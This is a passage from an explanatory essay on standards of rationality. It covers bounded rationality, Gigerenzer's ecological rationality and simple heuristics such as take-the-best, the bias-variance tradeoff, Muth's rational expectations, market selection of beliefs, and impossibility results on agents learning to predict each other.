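Thorstad objects that this makes it impossible to criticize a choice separately from the thinking behind it. His example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They usually show some awareness that their quick answer might be wrong. But checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for deciding when to check will miss some mistakes. Thorstad wants to say that the policy is rational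 but the quick reasoning and the belief it produces are not, which he can't say if beliefs inherit their rationality from the policy.

Another response is to lower the standard for acts, so that an adequate hotel room is a rational choice because it is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view like this. Thorstad replies with Slote's own case of a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more without delay or risk. It is hard to see why she should turn down the extra money. Simon's house seller is different because she has to wait and take a risk to get a better offer.

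Thorstad's solution is to judge the booking and the method of choosing it separately. The booking is rational only if no other booking has higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational only if no other way of deciding does. The effort of comparing hotels counts when we judge the method but not when we judge the booking. The woman therefore chose her method rationally but booked irrationally, and these two judgments are consistent.

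This seems right about the hotel, but it works less well for the digit of pi. If we keep expected utility theory's usual assumption of logical omniscience, the only rational bet is on the correct digit, so nine out of ten people who sensibly guess will act irrationally. To avoid this, Thorstad could judge their bets by their credence of 0.1 before computing the digit. But then the standard for acts also depends on how much someone has calculated, and the levels are no longer fully separate.

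Thorstad also argues from blame. In his example, a mother under pressure gives all her attention to food, school and the electricity bill, takes out a loan she can't repay, and loses the family's home. He thinks she allocated her attention rationally, but that her family can blame her for taking the loan, so taking it must have been irrational. This argument is less convincing, because her family might wish she had refused the loan and still not blame her, particularly if they know how little time she had to think about it.

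### Deciding how to decide

The time and effort that thinking takes also seem to create an infinite regress. In another of Thorstad's examples, you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. You could calculate carefully or use a rule of thumb, so you should first decide which to do. There are several ways to make that decision too, so you seem to need a third decision about how to make it. If you have to settle every earlier question before acting, you will never save anything.

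Some economists have tried to find a point at which the sequence converges. One approach is to define a single limiting problem that includes every possible act and every level of deliberation, and then look for the best option in it. But someone who doesn't have time to calculate her savings won't have time to solve this larger problem. Elster suggested that at some level people should stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. Thorstad agrees that they have to stop but thinks that satisficing doesn't explain when, since they still have to choose the aspiration level and the order in which to search.

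He again answers by keeping the levels apart. How much to save and how to think about saving are separate problems, and each can have a best answer whether or not you have solved the problem above it. People can probably choose for themselves only at the first few levels, because they have no way to control a twelfth level of deliberation. Even if they could control it, the best choice there would usually be not to deliberate.

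Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress differently. A program that spends half its time deciding what to think about has less time for anything else, and its average score reflects this, so nobody has to add up the time spent on each level of deliberation separately. On both accounts an agent can meet the standard without knowing that she meets it, just as a driver can take the shortest route without proving that it is the shortest.

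This removes the regress from the standard, but an agent still faces it in practice when deciding how to begin. To work out that one sample is best in the queue example, you would need to know roughly how hard the choices are and how long each sample takes. People may instead learn from experience when to stop thinking, or have a habit that works well without having chosen it.

### Excusing any error by its cost

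Critics worry that a defender of this view can excuse any mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort. In the queue example, guessing gives the most successes per unit of time if acting takes less than 6.25 times as long as taking a sample. One sample is best from there up to about 33.5 times as long, and three samples are best from 33.5 to about 55. If we know only that someone took one sample, we can assume an acting time that makes one the best number. The belief-relative standard had a similar problem, since a defender could invent beliefs and goals that made an action rational.

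Resource-rational analysis is particularly open to this charge because its method includes revising the assumptions when people don't behave as predicted. An estimate of the resources a decision uses explains very little if it is inferred only from the mistake it is meant to excuse. Researchers can answer the charge by measuring those resources separately, or by showing that estimates from one task predict behaviour in another. For example, if the time needed to act rises from 10 to 50 times the time needed to draw a sample, people should start taking more samples.

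An older experiment, which Simon describes, shows errors that limits of information and computation don't excuse. Participants had to guess the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X's and 30% O's. They could have been right 70% of the time by always guessing X. Instead they guessed X about as often as it appeared, and were right 58% of the time. These percentages are the same as for someone choosing queues from one sample.

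But always guessing X takes no samples, so once the participants had noticed that X was more common, the effort of thinking could hardly excuse them. Simon says that they acted as though the sequence had a pattern and tried to work out what it was. Looking for patterns may well be a good habit, since many sequences outside laboratories have them. That defence relies on a claim about people's usual surroundings, which someone would have to check, rather than on the effort a better strategy would have required.

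The philosopher Jennifer Carr raises a further objection, which Thorstad (2023) tries to answer in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*. Defenders of bounded rationality lower the standard because people have limited memory and processing speed. They don't lower it for other limits on how well people think, such as the tendency to overestimate how well they drive or to think too highly of their own side in a family argument. Carr argues that defenders could always have drawn a different line between the limits that lower the standard and those that don't.

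Thorstad proposes that only a person's fixed cognitive architecture should count as a limit, meaning the features of her mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. Her working memory capacity is one of these features, but the beliefs she holds in working memory are not. Nobody can change her architecture at the moment of choice. A driver with an inflated opinion of himself could have reached a more accurate one with the same architecture, so it doesn't excuse him. Thorstad admits that the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, but points out that we also distinguish culpable from innocent ignorance without being sure exactly where the line falls.

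In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad notes that the usual axioms require the same of toddlers and toads as of adults, although their minds are very different. It would be strange if none of those differences affected what is rational for them. But the structure of someone's mind determines only what they can do, not which of those things are worth the effort. For example, the overconfident driver could have looked up his accident record, but he may reply that he had better things to do.

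We can answer him by comparing the effort of checking a belief with what depends on it. If his opinion of himself affects how fast he drives, it is worth a few minutes of checking. By the same reasoning, Tomás needn't inspect every sweet in case it is a marble. The woman who wants to mine cheese on the moon could have phoned an astronomer before she sold her house. She was 99.9% certain she was right, but if the house was worth $300,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping it was worth $300, far more than the call would have cost.

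If she were completely certain, though, we would have to use probabilities other than her own to fault her for not calling. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, the probabilities come from the machine's designer. A person has no designer, so a defender of the bounded view needs another source for them, perhaps how often people who form beliefs the way she does turn out to be right.

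## The view that success counts, even with a false model

Rationality could also be judged solely by how often a way of forming beliefs turns out right. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the term "ecological rationality" for the view that a strategy is rational if it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it, whether or not it represents that environment correctly. On the bounded view, an agent who relies on a false belief is excused only if forming a better one would have taken too much time or effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that she may need no excuse, because a simple rule that ignores most of the facts can be more accurate than a complex one even when gathering information takes no effort and thinking takes no time.

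### Catching a ball

A baseball player running for a high ball usually ends up where it comes down. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that he "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that there is no evidence that brains do this, and that experiments show players using much simpler rules. If the ball is already high in the air, a player can use the gaze heuristic:

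1. Fix your gaze on the ball.
2. Start running.
3. Adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze stays constant.

Suppose the ball is 20 metres above his eyes and 20 metres away along the ground, so that he looks up at 45 degrees. To keep that angle, he has to be 10 metres away when the ball is 10 metres up, and 1 metre away when it is 1 metre up. The height and the distance reach zero together, so he meets the ball if he can run fast enough. He doesn't need to know anything about the ball's speed, its spin or the wind.

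The rule fails for a ball that has just left the bat. The player then has to change the third step and run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. He should run back if the image speeds up, because the ball will land behind him, and forward if it slows down.

This player has no false belief about the ball's path. He may have no belief about it, or one that doesn't affect how he runs. So the gaze heuristic shows that an agent can succeed without a correct model of the trajectory, but not that a false model can do better than a true one. The evidence for that stronger claim comes from predictions based on data.

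### Deciding for one reason

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on something you can't look up, such as which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives on its own:

$$v = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

R is the number of pairs for which the cue picks the right city and W the number for which it picks the wrong one, counting only pairs in which the two cities differ on the cue. The rule then has three steps:

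1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If one city has a 1 and the other does not, stop looking. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue, and guess if none are left.
3. Predict that the city with the 1 has the higher rate.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with data on 50 cities, including these four. The cues are ordered from most to least valid.

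| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vacancy rate below the median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature above the median | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment above the median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poverty above the median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public housing below the median | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

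Rent control has a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles has it and Chicago doesn't, so the rule picks Los Angeles without checking the other cues. Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so the rule checks vacancy rates next and picks Chicago. It needs all six cues to separate Los Angeles from New York. The rule gets five of the six pairs right but wrongly ranks New York above Chicago.

Once one cue separates the cities, anyone who uses the rule acts as though the remaining cues were uninformative. That is false, because they also carry information about homelessness.

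### The contest with regression

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, and with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the cue weights that best fit the data, allowing for correlations between cues. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that these contained 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. They fitted the methods to one half of the objects and then used them to predict comparisons within the other half.

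Of the three methods, regression best fitted the half of the data it had learned from, but it predicted the other half worst. It used 7.7 cues on average. Take-the-best used only 2.4 and predicted the other half most accurately, and tallying came second. Gigerenzer's group had expected take-the-best's simplicity to reduce its accuracy a little. When they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently said that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

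Take-the-best didn't beat every method. Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tried a Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depended on one another and took days to compute. It predicted better than take-the-best across the 20 problems, though by no more than about three percentage points on average. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other machine-learning methods at judging which of two German cities was larger. Take-the-best lost when the methods could learn from many cities, but the researchers had tested the methods partly on the cities used to train them, which favours methods that memorize. When Henry Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

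A variant of take-the-best helps to explain this success. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity taken alone, although the cues in the city data are correlated. The variant recalculates each cue's validity after taking account of the cues ranked above it, so it represents the relationships between cues more accurately. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this change lowered accuracy on the city data to the level of the complex methods, so take-the-best had predicted better because it ignored the correlations.

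### Why a false model can predict better

The explanation lies in how much a prediction depends on the sample that someone happened to learn from. Suppose that what you want to predict is y = f + ε, where f is the true average and ε is noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². From a random sample you arrive at a prediction p, which would have been different if you had drawn another sample. Let m be the average of p over all the samples you might have drawn. Then

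$$y - p = (f - m) + (m - p) + \varepsilon$$

Now square both sides and take the average over samples and noise. Since f − m is a fixed number, and m − p and ε are independent and each average zero, the products of different terms average out to nothing. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2] = (f-m)^2 + \mathbb{E}[(p-m)^2] + \sigma^2$$

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is how far off the method's average prediction is. The second is the variance, which is how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. The third is the noise in whatever you are predicting, which no method can remove.

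Imagine a farmer who wants to know how much each of two fertilisers adds to a plot's yield. The first adds 0 kilograms on average and the second adds 1, but other differences between plots add noise with a variance of 4. She tries each fertiliser on 2 plots.

If she estimates the effects separately, each estimate is the average of 2 plots. It has no bias and a variance of 4/2 = 2, so its expected squared error is 2. If she assumes that the fertilisers are identical, she uses the average of all 4 plots for both, which has a variance of only 4/4 = 1. That average tends towards 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for each fertiliser, so the squared bias is 0.25 and the total is 1.25. (These are errors in estimating the average effects. Predicting the result on a single new plot adds the noise of 4 to both figures.)

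With n plots per fertiliser, the error is 4/n if she estimates each fertiliser separately and 0.25 + 2/n if she treats them as identical. The two errors are equal when n is 8.

| Plots per fertiliser | Error if she assumes they are identical | Error if she estimates them separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

More data reduces variance but not bias, so with enough data the true model predicts best. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated daily temperatures using a cubic as the true curve, and fitted each model to 30 noisy readings. The quadratic predicted better than a tenth-degree curve, even though a tenth-degree curve can match a cubic exactly and a quadratic can't, however much data it gets. The cubic predicted best.

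Investors face a similar problem. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the best way to divide money among investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a comparison of equal splitting with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven investment problems. Although the other methods used ten years of stock data to estimate their parameters, none consistently earned better returns. However, equal splitting came fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk.

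Having a true model and predicting correctly are therefore different aims. With two plots of each fertiliser, the farmer predicts better by treating the fertilisers as identical, even if she is certain that they differ. But she doesn't have to believe that they are identical. She can assume it to make the prediction, as Schroeder's engineers rely on classical mechanics, while still believing that they differ. So the example shows that it can be rational to use a false model, but not that it can be rational to believe one.

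The model's usefulness also depends on what she uses it for. If she has to decide which fertiliser to buy and picks the one that did better on her 2 plots, she will choose the better fertiliser about 69% of the time, assuming the noise follows a normal distribution. The model that treats the fertilisers as identical estimates the yields more accurately, but she would have to toss a coin to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bias and variance simply add up for squared error, but combine differently if all misses count as equally bad. The contest between take-the-best and regression counted right and wrong answers, so the farmer's arithmetic doesn't apply to it exactly.

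### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists distinguish two standards for judgments. A coherence standard requires a person's beliefs and preferences to fit together according to the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. A correspondence standard requires her judgments to match the world. The woman who sold her house to mine cheese on the moon met the first and failed the second. Gigerenzer's group thinks psychologists have called people irrational too readily because they tested only for coherence. *Made to measure* (1999) goes further and argues that the structure of the environment makes internal criteria of rationality unnecessary.

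Take-the-best seems to break some rules of coherence. I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility with definite probabilities can't expect to do worse by looking at free information before she chooses, but take-the-best ignores most of the cues. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule still requires some coherence. To follow it, you have to rank the cues by validity, and you can't do that if you put rent control above vacancy rates, vacancy rates above temperature, and temperature above rent control.

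A correspondence standard also needs a definition of success. If fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, a program that marks every transaction as legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but never catches a fraud. In *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality*, Polonioli (2015) agrees that we should judge people by whether they achieve their goals, and not only by formal rules. But he presents much evidence that people often fail by that standard too, both in forming accurate beliefs and in practical matters. Someone can therefore accept ecological rationality as a standard without the usual optimism about human reasoning.

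If Tomás's strategy is to eat what looks like candy, he does well by this standard because that works almost everywhere, but he does badly if his environment is the company of Lucas, who hands out marbles. Defenders need a way to decide how narrowly to describe an environment, since under a narrow enough description every strategy that fails once is irrational. The demon's victim is a problem for this view, as she was for reliabilism, because her methods fail in the only environment she has and so seem to count as irrational.

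### Knowing which rule to use

Critics object that someone who uses a simple rule must already know a lot about her environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that take-the-best seems to require little effort partly because nobody counts the work of finding the cues' validities and sorting them. In the contest, the validities came from the training half of the data, and the researchers had already supplied the cues.

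She also has to know when a rule will work. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed, take-the-best had no bias and still predicted worse than the variant that allows for relations between cues. The farmer has the same difficulty. If the second fertiliser added 4 kilograms instead of 1, treating the two as identical would be worse even with a single plot of each, with an error of 6 instead of 4. To know whether the false model will help, she needs a rough idea of the difference between the fertilisers, which is what she was trying to find out.

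One reply is that people can learn which rule works without being able to explain why. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had participants play bank consultants who judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. They gave no feedback on the first 24 pairs. After that, take-the-best was right about 90% of the time for one group, while a rule that weighs and adds all the cues was right about as often for the other. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and rarer in the second.

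People also learn about their surroundings without being taught. *Implicit Statistical Learning in Real-World Environments Leads to Ecologically Rational Decision Making* found that healthy kinds of food are more likely to be organic, and that shoppers have accurate impressions of how healthy and how common organic products are in many food categories.

Someone new to a task can use a more cautious rule and stop looking up cues only when two of them point to the same option. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that this works well when she knows little about the validity of the cues and can look them up easily.

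Defenders can add that complex methods need a suitable environment too. *Cognitive success* cites proofs that no method of learning from experience is reliable in every possible environment. Regression assumes that the effects of the cues add up, and it does badly when they don't.

These replies explain how people can come to use a suitable rule, but they also show how much a false model's success depends on accuracy. The consultants had to learn which cues to trust, and the shoppers' impressions of organic food were true. When feedback is rare, as it is for someone deciding whether to sell her house, it is much less clear how anyone would come to use the right rule.

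### Ignoring information or giving it little weight

The contest compared methods that ignore a lot of information with one that uses all of its data without discounting any. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that the contest left out the methods in between. A Bayesian starts with a prior, her belief before seeing the data, and the stronger her prior, the less the data change her mind.

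Parpart and colleagues proved that an infinitely strong prior produces tallying. They consider a Bayesian who knows which way each cue points and expects all the weights to be small. As her prior gets stronger, the estimated weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach one. In the limit, she gives every cue the same weight, so she just counts them. Take-the-best comes from a different prior, so strong that no amount of data can make her take account of correlations between cues.

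Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the priors on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every one. The advantage of simple rules over ordinary regression depended on having little data. For house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons but lost when they learned from 100. They conclude that simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions about the environment are roughly right, and that it is rarely, if ever, best to throw information away.

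The farmer can improve her estimates in the same way. Suppose she starts from the average of all 4 plots and moves each estimate a fraction k of the way towards the average for its own fertiliser. Her expected squared error is then

$$1 + k^2 + 0.25(1-k)^2$$

Treating the fertilisers as identical (k = 0) gives an error of 1.25, while estimating each separately (k = 1) gives 2. The error is lowest at k = 0.2, where it is 1.20. The gain is small here, but with 8 plots of each fertiliser, both extreme methods give an error of 0.5 and k = 0.5 reduces it to 0.375.

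This is a strong objection to the claim that ignoring information is best even when using it takes no effort. But the farmer can calculate the best fraction only if she knows the true difference and the noise. With 2 plots of each, any fraction above 0.4 is worse than ignoring the difference. Similarly, some intermediate prior predicts best on the 20 data sets, but an agent would have to choose the prior's strength before seeing how well it predicted.

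*Beyond qualified ignorance* takes this reply further. It assumes that most uncertainty in the natural world can't be quantified, and argues that it therefore makes little sense to look for the optimal method, and that we should ask which available procedures predict well. This question is reasonable but doesn't automatically favour simple rules, since an agent can also test a procedure that gives information a little weight. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes one such procedure, which fits take-the-best or tallying to the data and then runs a regression that pulls the weights towards that answer.

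Defenders can also appeal to limits on computation. Parpart and colleagues accept that the intermediate methods may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case people might use simple rules as efficient approximations to them. That would justify the rules, but only by returning to the trade-off between accuracy and effort that Gigerenzer's group set out to replace.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives a different defense of stopping early. It proves that if an agent is unsure how reliable its cues are and tries to minimize a quantity called expected free energy, its best policy is to go through the cues in order of validity and stop before the end, much as take-the-best does. If the agent is fairly sure how reliable its cues are and they are all equally valid, it should use every cue, which amounts to tallying. Expected free energy isn't the same as prediction error, so this result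 doesn't contradict the finding that intermediate priors predict best.

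## The view that rational agents predict correctly on average

The farmer who treats her two fertilisers as identical predictably underestimates the better one, by half a kilogram on average. Many economists assume that rational agents don't make predictable errors. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations rational. On this view, a rational agent can still be wrong on any given occasion, but her errors average zero, and she could not have predicted their direction from what she knew in advance.

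The woman who relied on a 90% forecast of rain meets this standard if it rains on nine in ten days with such a forecast, even though the day she spent alone in the cinema was dry. She fails it if she keeps trusting a friend who usually lies.

### A price that depends on what people expect

Muth's main example is a crop that farmers can't store and have to plant before they know what it will sell for. Suppose the crop is potatoes, and measure every quantity by its distance from normal. Let p^e be the price that farmers expect, γ the extra tonnes they grow for each extra dollar they expect, β the extra tonnes that buyers will take for each dollar off the price, and u the extra tonnes that come from good weather. The price is then

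$$p = -\frac{\gamma p^e + u}{\beta}$$

Suppose γ is 1 and β is 2. In older theories, farmers expect last year's price. If that price was $10 above normal, they grow 10 extra tonnes and the price falls to $5 below normal. The next year they expect that lower price, grow 5 tonnes too few, and the price rises to $2.50 above normal, so every forecast is on the wrong side of normal. Muth quotes the economist Henry Schultz, who saw that this assumption implies farmers don't learn from experience, but thought such behaviour was "not to be ruled out as extremely improbable".

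If all the farmers expect a price x dollars above normal, they will push the average price to x/2 dollars below normal. The only expectation that comes true on average is x = 0, so the rational expectation is the normal price. Farmers who hold it will still be wrong in most years. Good weather might add 4 tonnes to the harvest and lower the price by $2, but nobody could have known that at planting time. If I is everything the farmers know when they plant, their expectations are rational when

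$$\mathbb{E}[\,p - p^e \mid I\,] = 0$$

This rules out any error whose direction they could have predicted from I, for example from last year's price.

Muth showed that rational forecasts should understate actual changes, so the understatement that surveys had found in businesses' forecasts need not be a systematic error. Suppose the predictable part of a price is equally likely to be $4 above or below normal, and the weather then adds or subtracts $3. The variance of the forecasts is 16 and that of the prices is 16 + 9 = 25. The line that best relates forecasts to prices therefore has a slope of 16/25, so forecasts rise by only 64 cents for each dollar that prices rise. The older theory implies a negative slope, which the surveys did not find.

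Muth's claim is about the average of firms' expectations, and it is more modest than the word "rational" suggests. He described it as a hypothesis about what firms do, not advice about what they ought to do, and he didn't claim that they solve equations or agree with one another. The hypothesis could be true of the potato market even if one farmer were too hopeful every year, as long as the errors of others cancelled hers out.

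It also gives farmers the true values of γ and β. People who have to estimate these values from a few harvests might forecast more accurately with some bias, as the farmer with the fertilisers did.

### The gain that a systematic error leaves

Muth argued that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an "insider" could profit from it by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts. After a year of high potato prices, a farmer who understood the pattern would plant something else while her neighbours planted too many potatoes. As more farmers did this, the price swings would shrink, and the gain from doing it would disappear once farmers' average expectation matched the theory's prediction.

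An encyclopedia entry on Econlib applies the same reasoning to shares. Investors search every source of information, including patterns in past prices, for shares that will do better than average. If shares reliably rose each January, investors would buy them in December and push up December's price until the January rise disappeared. The remaining price changes are those nobody could predict.

This is a strong argument about prices in markets where people can profit from one another's mistakes, but it gives much less reason to expect any particular person to be right. Someone can profit by buying a house cheaply from the woman who wants to mine cheese on the moon, and she can go on believing the cheese is there. There may be no way to profit from other mistakes, such as the belief that a faulty gas heater is safe.

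Finding the error also costs money. The economist Stephen DeCanio, in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979), complained that the literature was vague about how people could form rational expectations. He objected that whether competition drives out producers who lack such expectations depends on how costly and difficult the expectations are to form. A farmer can keep her worse forecast and stay in business if a better one would cost her more than it earned.

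### Whether competition removes false beliefs

A false belief could also lose influence because the people who hold it lose money. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition favours firms that happen to behave profitably, whether or not they planned to. In 1953, Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) examine a version that they say people often wrongly attribute to Friedman, in which traders with more accurate beliefs grow richer until prices reflect their beliefs.

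Suppose each day has an even chance of rain. Ann's credence in rain is 0.5 and Bill's is 0.8. They start with equal wealth and spend the same fraction of it each day. They divide the rest, in proportion to their credences, between an asset that pays out if it rains and one that pays out if it doesn't. This is the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. The price of the rain asset is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 0.65.

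On a rainy day, Bill's wealth grows relative to Ann's by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. On a dry day, hers grows relative to his by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After ten rainy days and ten dry ones, she has about 87 times as much wealth as Bill, and the price of the rain asset is 0.503. Blume and Easley point out that wealth moves between traders exactly as a Bayesian's credence moves between hypotheses.

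They prove a more general result for traders who maximize expected utility and can buy an asset for every possible outcome. Each period's outcome is independent of the others, the traders don't change their beliefs, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Each trader has a survival index:

$$s_i = \log \delta_i - \sum_k \rho_k \log \frac{\rho_k}{\rho_{i,k}}$$

Here ρ_k is the true probability of outcome k, ρ_{i,k} is trader i's credence in it, and δ_i is her discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. The sum is zero if her credences are correct and positive otherwise. Trader i's consumption shrinks towards zero if another trader has a higher index.

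Someone patient enough can therefore survive with false beliefs. If Bill's discount factor is more than 1.25 times Ann's, he ends up with nearly everything and the price of the rain asset settles at 0.8. If his credence in rain were 0.6, a discount factor just over 2% higher than hers would be enough.

Selection also favours the most accurate trader even if she is wrong. Suppose Ann and Bill are replaced by two equally patient traders, Carla and Dan, whose credences in rain are 0.4 and 0.7. When they are equally rich, the price is 0.55. Carla's credence is closer to the true probability of 0.5, so she gradually takes over and the price moves to 0.4, further from the truth than where it began. As *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* puts it, the market destroys the accuracy it could gain by balancing opposite biases. The paper also gives conditions under which a market keeps this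 gain when some traders' beliefs depend partly on its consensus.

In 1990, Bradford De Long and three colleagues described another way for mistaken traders to prosper. Suppose a safe asset returns 2% a year and a risky one returns 6% on average. A cautious investor with accurate beliefs might put 40% of her money in the risky asset and earn 3.6% on average. An investor who is too optimistic about the risky asset might put in 90% and earn 5.6% on average. In De Long and colleagues' model, the mistaken traders' changes of mood also make prices riskier, which deters others from betting against them.

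The optimist has still chosen badly by his own preferences if he would want less risk once he saw it correctly. A high average return also doesn't guarantee survival. An investment that is equally likely to gain 80% or lose 60% each year returns 10% on average, but one good year and one bad year leave 72% of the original money. So this result is compatible with Blume and Easley's theorem, but it shows that false beliefs needn't lead to low earnings.

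### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Ann's forecast does not affect the weather, but if she and another person are trying to predict each other, acting on her forecast may change what he does. In game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium when each one's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Players who predict one another correctly and respond optimally are therefore in equilibrium, but it is unclear how they would learn to predict one another correctly.

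Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that people who play the same game repeatedly can learn to predict each other's play if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees what the others do, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays optimally given those beliefs. The players' predictions then become accurate with probability 1, and they end up playing much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. A tiny probability is enough for the same reason that Ann would have overtaken Bill even if she had started with a tiny share of the wealth.

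*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's strategy is among those the other considers. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

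The economist John Nachbar argued from 1997 onwards that the condition is hard to meet in many games. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, explain his point with the game of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other chooses by tossing a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. If B has shown six heads and four tails, A might estimate her chance of heads at 7/12. His best choice is then to show heads for certain, not 7/12 of the time. B reasons similarly and also makes a definite choice. So neither is tossing a coin, and each player's beliefs rule out what the other is doing.

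### Matching pennies with private prizes

Foster and Young then proved a result without assuming anything about the players' initial beliefs or how they learn. Their players bet treats instead of money. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a cola or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows how much he or she likes each treat, but not how much the other player likes it. In the formal version, every payoff includes a small random amount, drawn once before the first round, and each player sees only his or her own payoffs.

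The argument is simplest for players who care only about the next round:

1. A studies the past rounds and predicts that B will show tails. He wants to match her, so he shows tails for certain.
2. If B predicts well, she expects tails from him and shows heads.
3. A's prediction has turned out false because he acted on it. For both players to predict well, at least one of them has to choose at random.
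4. A player who maximizes expected utility chooses at random only if both sides are worth exactly the same to her.
5. The probability that they are ever worth exactly the same is zero.

To see why, suppose that B gains 1 if she wins with heads and 1.1 if she wins with tails, and loses 1 whenever the coins match. If p is her credence that A will show heads, then heads is worth 1 − 2p to her and tails is worth 2.1p − 1. She is indifferent between them only if p is 20/41. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so her way of learning can give at most about a million different predictions. Those predictions can't depend on her own tastes, because A doesn't know her tastes and can't act on them. Since her tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the chance that any of these predictions leaves her exactly indifferent is zero.

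Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. Either player can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so if both predict well, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one were almost certain to show a particular side, the other would predict this and expect to win. Good prediction would therefore require both to choose at random for many rounds in a row, which again requires their tastes to satisfy an exact equation.

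If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the opponent's real ones goes to zero, which still allows occasional bad forecasts. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

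The theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires the players to randomize over all their actions, along with some games built from these, so it doesn't show that prediction fails everywhere. For example, drivers choosing a side of the road want other drivers to predict them, so acting on a prediction helps make it true.

### Which assumption to give up

The theorem counts against assuming both that the players maximize expected utility perfectly and that they learn to predict each other, so in games like this we have to give up at least one of these assumptions. It can't show that the players are irrational, because the first assumption is one of its premises.

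If we relax perfect maximization slightly and let players choose at random whenever the two sides are nearly equal in value, both can come close to tossing fair coins, predict each other well and lose almost nothing. Good prediction is impossible when players insist on the better option, however small the difference. This fits Simon's satisficing better than Muth's reply to Simon that economic models "do not assume enough rationality".

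Giving up accurate prediction may weaken Muth's view less than it seems to. Suppose that, given the history so far, half of B's possible opponents have tastes that would make them show heads now, and the other half would show tails. Her best forecast is a 0.5 chance of heads. That is right on average across these opponents but wrong by 0.5 about the one she has. Foster and Young make the same point about rational expectations. A player can correctly work out what past play reveals about her opponent's payoffs, and her prediction will still be far from correct for almost all opponents.

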